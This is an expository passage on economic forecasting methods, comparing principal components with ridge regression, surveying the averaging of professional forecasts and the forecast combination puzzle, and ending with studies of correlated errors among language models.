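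The last two columns show whether components after the fifth improve the forecast, and for most types of target they did not. Using all 50 components without shrinkage raised the median squared error by 23% one quarter ahead. Bayesian averaging reduced the error for inventories and orders by 15% one quarter ahead, but not four quarters ahead. Stock and Watson consider the evidence for such exceptions delicate because it changes with the horizon and the way errors are measured.

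The estimated weights varied more than the forecast errors. For about a quarter of the series, Bayesian averaging put at least 90% of its squared weight on the first five components. For another quarter, it put only about 5% there, the same share as if the weight were spread evenly over 100 components. But forecasts that spread the weight widely were seldom much better, so widely spread estimated weights are poor evidence that the signal is widely spread.

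### Principal components against ridge regression

Boot and Keijsers ran the contest most closely designed to test the theory of weaker factors. They forecast each of the 127 series in FRED-MD from its own past and all the others. Theory implies that the accuracy of ridge regression worsens relative to that of principal components when T is small relative to N, so they varied the length of the estimation window while keeping the predictors fixed. The windows ranged from a third of N, or about 43 months, to four thirds of N, or about 170 months.

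The evaluation covers 1980 to 2023. At each date, Boot and Keijsers chose the ridge penalty and the number of components, up to 50, based on the squared errors of earlier forecasts. They did not choose these settings from past data in their simulations.

Principal components beat ridge for roughly 10% of the series with windows of about 150 months, and for close to 40% with windows of 43 months. The rise was not perfectly steady as the windows shortened, but its direction agrees with the theory.

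In a second test, Boot and Keijsers forecast the same three-month period from monthly data and from quarterly data, for the 102 series available at both frequencies. Ten years of data give 120 monthly observations or 40 quarterly ones. The table shows the share of series for which principal components had the smaller error.

| Data | Observations | Against ridge | Against random projections |
|---|---|---|---|
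| Monthly | 120 | 12.7% | 5.9% |
| Quarterly | 40 | 19.6% | 18.6% |

Principal components again did relatively better with fewer observations. But ridge won for most of the series in every version of the contest, even though the convergence rates never favour ridge.

One possible explanation is persistent noise, which favoured ridge in Boot and Keijsers's small simulated panels. Another is that the series contain small direct signals about the target, outside the common factors. The contest does not distinguish between these explanations. It also counts how often each method wins, not by how much, so ridge would appear far better even if its forecasts were only 1% better for 90% of the series.

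Results for individual series can change sharply with the data frequency. Boot and Keijsers use the Diebold–Mariano statistic, which divides the average difference in squared errors by its standard error, so values beyond about ±2 are conventionally significant. For the Swiss franc–dollar exchange rate, the statistic was 3.32 in favour of ridge with monthly data and 2.23 in favour of principal components with quarterly data. Exchange rates are hard to forecast, and with 102 series some extreme values will occur by chance, so the shift across the whole panel is better evidence than any one series. As the window shortened, most series moved in the same direction, especially output and prices, though housing was an exception.

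Ridge's success is compatible with Stock and Watson's finding that shrinkage did not improve on five factors, because the methods shrink components differently. Stock and Watson's methods shrink a component more if its t-statistic is small. With 50 components and 100 quarters, two or three irrelevant ones will have t-statistics above 2 by chance, and these methods will keep much of their coefficients. Ridge shrinks a component more if its variance is small, whatever its relation to the target, so it removes most of a low-variance component even when its past fit looks impressive.

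Stock and Watson fixed the number of factors at five, while Boot and Keijsers chose it from as many as 50, which adds another source of error. Part of ridge's advantage may therefore come from the difficulty of making this choice. That difficulty also mattered in the 2002 contest, where always using two factors forecast real activity better than choosing the number with a criterion.

### A panel of 1,555 predictors

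Recent contests use much larger panels, where weak factors should matter more. In August 2026, Hounyo and Li forecast eight quarterly US series. Four were macroeconomic (GDP, industrial production, inflation and unemployment) and four financial (share prices, their expected volatility, the oil price and house prices). Their predictors were 126 monthly series from FRED-MD and 1,429 monthly series on stock returns in eleven countries or regions, including the United States, from 1996 to 2024.

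The estimation sample covers 60 quarters, or 180 months, and the panel has 8.6 times as many predictors as months (N/T = 8.6). By the earlier formula, if a factor's strength d is 20, principal components could shrink the forecast to about 70% of the right size. In such a panel, first selecting predictors related to the target could improve the forecast substantially.

Hounyo and Li scale the predictors by their relation to the target and then select among them. They report that this method consistently improved on methods based on principal components, at horizons from one quarter to two years. The selected predictors often measured interest rates, spreads, company debt and profitability, which fits the importance of nominal factors in Boivin and Ng's contest.

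In their simulations where the target depended only on its own past and a factor with sizeable loadings on about 5% of 2,000 predictors, the method's squared error one quarter ahead was 21% lower than that of principal components with 30 quarters of data and 10% lower with 60. The advantage shrinks with a longer record because principal components then estimate the loadings better.

This is encouraging for target-guided selection, but it does not show that 1,555 predictors are better than 126. A method that selects predictors can beat principal components on a large panel just by ignoring series that did not belong in it. The test is also short, since setting aside 60 quarters for estimation leaves about 54 to forecast, or fewer than seven separate two-year periods.

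Hounyo and Li also tried boosting, a machine-learning technique that builds a forecast in many small steps, each adding a little of whichever factor best explains the remaining error. They report further gains on the US data. In their main simulations, however, boosting with 50 steps raised the squared error for every method in every setting. Those simulations have a stable linear relationship between the factors and the target, which leaves little for boosting to improve. The gains on real data might arise because the true relationship is more complicated, or because more methods were tried.

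### The pandemic and changing relationships

The theorems assume that the loadings and the target equation are stable, or change slowly enough to ignore. The weaker results after 1985 suggest that the relationship between factors and targets changes. Hounyo and Li found a clear break in their method's choice of predictors at the Covid-19 pandemic.

Re-estimating on a moving window lets a forecaster adapt to such changes, but a shorter window leaves fewer observations per predictor (a higher N/T), which makes the factors harder to estimate just when the old estimates have become unreliable. Selecting predictors by their recent relation to the target adapts even faster, but it also responds to correlations that arose by chance in a few extreme months.

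The pandemic also complicates the scoring, because Boot and Keijsers report shares for 1980–2023 as a whole, including 2020, when employment and output moved far outside their earlier range. For some targets, a few months in that year could determine which method has the smaller average squared error. The period since the pandemic is still too short to rank the methods on its own, because even three years of monthly forecasts contain only three non-overlapping twelve-month outcomes.

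## Averaging the forecasts of people and of models

Forecasts of the same outcome are themselves correlated predictors, and the simplest way to combine them is to average them. Let y_t be the outcome and ŷ_it the forecast of person or model i. If all the forecasters share an error s_t, and each also makes an individual error w_it, then

ŷ_it = y_t + s_t + w_it

Suppose the individual errors are independent with variance σ_w² and the shared error has variance σ_s². The average of k forecasts then has a mean squared error of

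σ_s² + σ_w²/k

As with averaged predictors, adding forecasters shrinks only the second part, so the mean squared error of the average cannot fall below the first part, σ_s². The errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ = σ_s²/(σ_s² + σ_w²), so this minimum is ρ times one forecaster's mean squared error.

Part of this floor comes from shocks that no one could foresee. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts – On Why Averaging beats Optimal Linear Weights*, split the outcome into the best possible forecast, μ_t, and an unforeseeable shock. Every forecaster's error includes this shock, even if the forecaster always gives μ_t. A high error correlation may therefore mean that forecasters think alike, or only that the target is hard to predict.

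The gain from averaging is easier to observe than the floor on its error. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (Siqueira Neto and Fontanari, 2022) restates the identity that the squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance. If two people forecast 1% and 3% and the outcome is 4%, their squared errors average 5, the variance of the forecasts is 1, and the average forecast of 2% has a squared error of 4. The gain is therefore the variance of the forecasts, which is known before the outcome. But this variance is a poor guide to the error that remains. With ρ = 0.8 and many forecasters, the mean squared error of the average is four times the variance of the forecasts.

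### Surveys of economists

Diebold and colleagues measured the floor on the error of averaged forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs every quarter and which has had about 40 members since 1990. For each group size and each quarter from late 1968 to mid-2023, they drew 30,000 random groups and averaged each group's forecasts of US output growth and inflation. The table's ratios compare the mean squared error of a group's average with that of a single member. The last two columns are root mean squared errors in percentage points at annual rates, calculated from their estimates.

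| Target | Quarters ahead | ρ | Ratio, 5 members | Ratio, 15 members | One member | Unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Growth | 4 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| Inflation | 1 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Inflation | 4 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

Averaging five forecasters achieves most of the gain. For forecasts one quarter ahead, increasing the group from 10 members to 40 would lower the mean squared error by only about 2% for growth and 5% for inflation. Diebold and colleagues conclude that 5 to 10 representative forecasters are nearly enough. Individual groups can do much better or worse than the average group. Batchelor and Dua (1995) therefore proposed, in *Forecaster Diversity and the Benefits of Combining Forecasts*, reporting the probability that combining reduces the error variance as well as the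 expected reduction.

The correlation for growth may depend heavily on a few quarters. At one quarter ahead, the mean squared error for one member is 18.6 over the whole period. A single quarter in which everyone misses by 30 points, as could happen in a pandemic, would account for about 4 of that. Without such a quarter, ρ would be about 0.74 instead of 0.80.

Siqueira Neto and Fontanari used the same survey but covered 20 indicators. They treated each indicator, quarter and horizon as a separate contest, which gave 15,455 contests with an average of 35 participants each. The average of the participants' forecasts missed by 20% of the outcome, a randomly chosen participant by 22% and a standard time-series model by 31%. The contest winners missed by 15%, but nobody could have identified them in advance. The average beat most participants in 67% of contests and all of them in 1.5%.

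The gain over a typical member is therefore about 9% in this study. In Diebold and colleagues' study, the root mean squared error falls by 10% for growth and 24% for inflation. Percentage errors are a rough measure because they become huge when the outcome is close to zero. In about 3% of the contests, the average forecast's error was larger than the outcome itself.

### Common news and copying

Forecasters read the same statistics and the same news, and they can see one another's forecasts. Elliott and Liao tried to isolate the errors that forecasters could have avoided. They took every pair of survey members with at least 40 quarters of growth forecasts in common, and used a simple autoregression as a stand-in for the best possible forecast. The members' deviations from the autoregression were positively correlated in every pair, and highly correlated in most. However, if the members all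 knew something that the autoregression left out, their shared knowledge would appear as a shared error.

Copying is even harder to detect, and it does not always make the average less accurate. Suppose the shared and individual errors each have a variance of 0.5, so that ρ is 0.5. If every member of a large group moves halfway towards the group's average before publishing, the variance of the individual errors falls to 0.125 and ρ rises to 0.8, but the average is as accurate as before. If the members instead move halfway towards the first forecast published, half of that forecast's individual error becomes part of everyone's. ρ then rises to 0.83, close to the 0.8 above, but the floor on the average's error variance rises from 0.5 to 0.625.

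Researchers can use a survey's forecasts to estimate how much accuracy the average would lose with fewer forecasters of the same kind, but not how much it would gain if the forecasters worked in isolation or if the survey recruited people with different information.

### Subtracting a persistent error

Averaging more forecasts can't remove an error they all share, but past errors can sometimes predict it. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) revisits the example Bates and Granger used to introduce forecast combination in 1969, monthly forecasts of airline passenger miles in 1953. The two forecasting methods had mean squared errors of 196 and 188, and their average had 150. The errors of the average had an autocorrelation of about 0.54. Adding half of the previous month's error to each new combined forecast reduced the mean squared error to 103, a larger improvement than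 averaging had achieved.

If the errors have autocorrelation r, this correction multiplies their variance by 1.25 − r, so it helps when r is above 0.25 and hurts when r is below 0.25. With r = 0.54, the formula gives 0.71, and the actual ratio was 0.69. Twelve months are only an illustration, but Liu and Vasnev also found in the US survey that correcting by about half the last error often improved the average forecast noticeably at one quarter ahead. At four quarters ahead, the benefit largely disappeared because the last known error was too old.

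Earlier research cited by Liu and Vasnev found that one reason for such persistence is that the average forecast adjusts too slowly to news. The correction fails if the persistence ends. In Liu and Vasnev's simulations of a sudden drop in persistence, the correction raised the mean squared error after the drop by 11% when the coefficient was fixed at one half, and by 21% when it was estimated from past errors.

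### Why equal weights are hard to beat

In practice, a plain average usually does as well as estimated weights or better, a pattern that Stock and Watson named the forecast combination puzzle in 2004. Elliott and Liao explain it by comparing the error added by estimating the weights with the error that ideal weights would remove. Weights on m forecasts that must add up to one require m − 1 estimated coefficients, and with T past outcomes, estimating them raises the mean squared error by a share of about (m − 1)/T. Estimated weights beat the average only if the ideal weights would have improved on it by more than that.

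The possible gain over equal weights is often small. Suppose two forecasters' errors have variances of 1 and 1.2 and a correlation of 0.8. The ideal weights are 0.72 and 0.28, and they lower the mean squared error from 0.988 with equal weights to 0.966, or about 2%. Estimating the weights would take about 43 quarters of data just to do as well as equal weights, but members of the US survey stay for 15 quarters on average.

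Elliott and Liao also drew correlation matrices at random, assuming equally accurate forecasters, no negative correlations and no negative ideal weights. With seven forecasters and 100 past outcomes, estimating the weights increases the error by 6%, and nearly all the possible gains from ideal weights were smaller than that. With 200 outcomes the increase is 3%, which was still larger than about 90% of the gains. They also compared the plain average with estimated weights for 6,648 groups of three survey members with more than 40 quarters in common. The plain average was more accurate out of sample in about half of the groups.

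In the US survey, unequal weights can improve little on equal ones. Diebold and colleagues examined ten members who forecast growth in every quarter from 2010 to 2019. Of the 55 variances and covariances of their errors, 53 were within 10% of the median.

High correlation also makes the estimated weights erratic. For two equally good forecasters with 40 past outcomes, the estimated weight has a standard error of 0.24 around its true value of 0.5 when their errors have a correlation of 0.8, and 0.49 when the correlation is 0.95. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) cites earlier work showing that estimated weights are often further from the ideal ones than equal weights are. Erratic weights do little harm while the correlation lasts, because changing the weights on two nearly identical forecasts barely changes their average. In both cases, the expected squared error is 2.5% higher than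 with the ideal weights. But if the correlation later drops from 0.95 to 0.8, the erratic weights make it about 11% higher.

*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, adds that estimated weights can make a combination of unbiased forecasts biased. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) gives a different kind of explanation. When two combinations use the same models, variation in those models can prevent a comparison of the combinations from showing that one set of weights is better.

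Equal weights do badly when a survey contains many nearly identical forecasts. Elliott and Liao simulated eight equally accurate forecasters, some with uncorrelated errors and the rest with almost identical ones. The ideal combination averages the forecasters with uncorrelated errors and gives the others no weight. The table shows mean squared errors, which include an unavoidable shock with a variance of 1. The estimated methods use 100 past outcomes, and "best subset" is the plain average of whichever group had the smallest past error.

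| Forecasters worth averaging | Ideal weights | Estimated weights | Equal weights | Best subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | 1.50 | 1.61 | 1.74 | 1.53 |
| 5 of 8 | 1.20 | 1.29 | 1.30 | 1.26 |
| 7 of 8 | 1.14 | 1.23 | 1.16 | 1.21 |

Dropping forecasters helps a lot when six of the eight are redundant, but when only one is redundant, even searching for the best subset does more harm than good.

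Some surveys leave more room to improve on the plain average. In *Combining expert forecasts*, Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013) tested many ways of combining forecasts from the European Central Bank's survey. Few beat the plain average for output growth or unemployment, but the evidence of improvement was stronger for inflation. Errors in the US survey are also less correlated for inflation.

### Factors in forecasts and in their errors

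A factor model can describe a panel of forecasts in two opposite ways. *A dynamic factor model framework for forecast combination* (Chan, Stock and Watson, 1999) treats the common factor as the signal. Forecast i is λ_iμ_t plus noise, where μ_t is again the best possible forecast. The paper makes a diffusion index forecast from the first principal component of the forecasts.

This worked well in simulations, where the forecasters' errors were independent. Chan and colleagues then tried it on 215 monthly US series, each with 49 forecasts from computer methods that used only the series' own past. The simulation in the table has 20 forecasts with loadings that average 0.6. Its errors are relative to those of a forecaster who knows μ_t, while the errors on real data are relative to those of an autoregression.

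| Method | Simulation | Real data, 1 month ahead | Real data, 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.21 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| First principal component | 1.13 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| Ridge, shrinking towards equal weights | 1.17 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Least squares (nearly, for real data) | 1.41 | 1.81 | 1.86 |

The principal component was more accurate than the plain average in this simulation but less accurate on real data, and much less accurate at twelve months. At that horizon, the plain average also had a mean squared error 10% below that of the best single method. Chan and colleagues suggest that large correlations among the forecasters' errors may explain why the simulated and real results differ. The principal component picks up these shared errors. It also requires estimating a slope and an intercept, which the plain average fixes at one and zero.

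The alternative is to look for factors in the forecast errors. Members of the European survey tend to overstate or understate growth together, so *Combining Forecasts under Structural Breaks Using Graphical LASSO* (2022) models their errors as common factors plus an individual part. Lee and Seregina (2020) use the same split in *Learning from Forecast Errors*. They subtract the estimated factors, assume that each remaining error is directly related to only a few others, and calculate weights from the resulting covariance matrix. They report that these weights forecast macroeconomic series better than equal weights do.

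As with predictors, no weights can remove an error that affects every forecaster equally. If one forecaster's error contains s_t and another's contains 1.5s_t, weights of 3 and −2 cancel s_t exactly, but they multiply the variance of the individual errors by 13. The best weights therefore usually cancel only part of the shared error.

### Language models

Language models also make correlated errors, which limits the benefit of averaging their answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. They counted only questions that both models got wrong, because accurate models agree on right answers anyway. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random.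 Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%.

More accurate models shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies. The equation that Kim and colleagues fitted to the first leaderboard predicts that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, give the same wrong answer 74% of the time.

They also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions. Measured against human ratings, the errors of two typical models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. An eccentric human rating would add the same error to every model, just as an unforeseeable shock adds the same error to every forecast in a survey. A faulty answer key has a similar effect. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines questions on which all or nearly all of 37 models chose the same wrong answer, and attributes such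 agreement to flaws in the test.

When models share mistakes, combining their answers can be less accurate than using the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of 15 models answered 90.5% of legal questions correctly, but a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3% right. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Unequal skill probably explains part of the gap, since the vote gave weaker models the same weight as the best one.

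At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this does not by itself show that a better voting rule could recover most of the missing answers. If each question had four options, 15 independent random guessers would include a right answer 98.7% of the time. These tests also used questions with known answers. In forecasting, an unforeseeable outcome would add another error shared by all the models.
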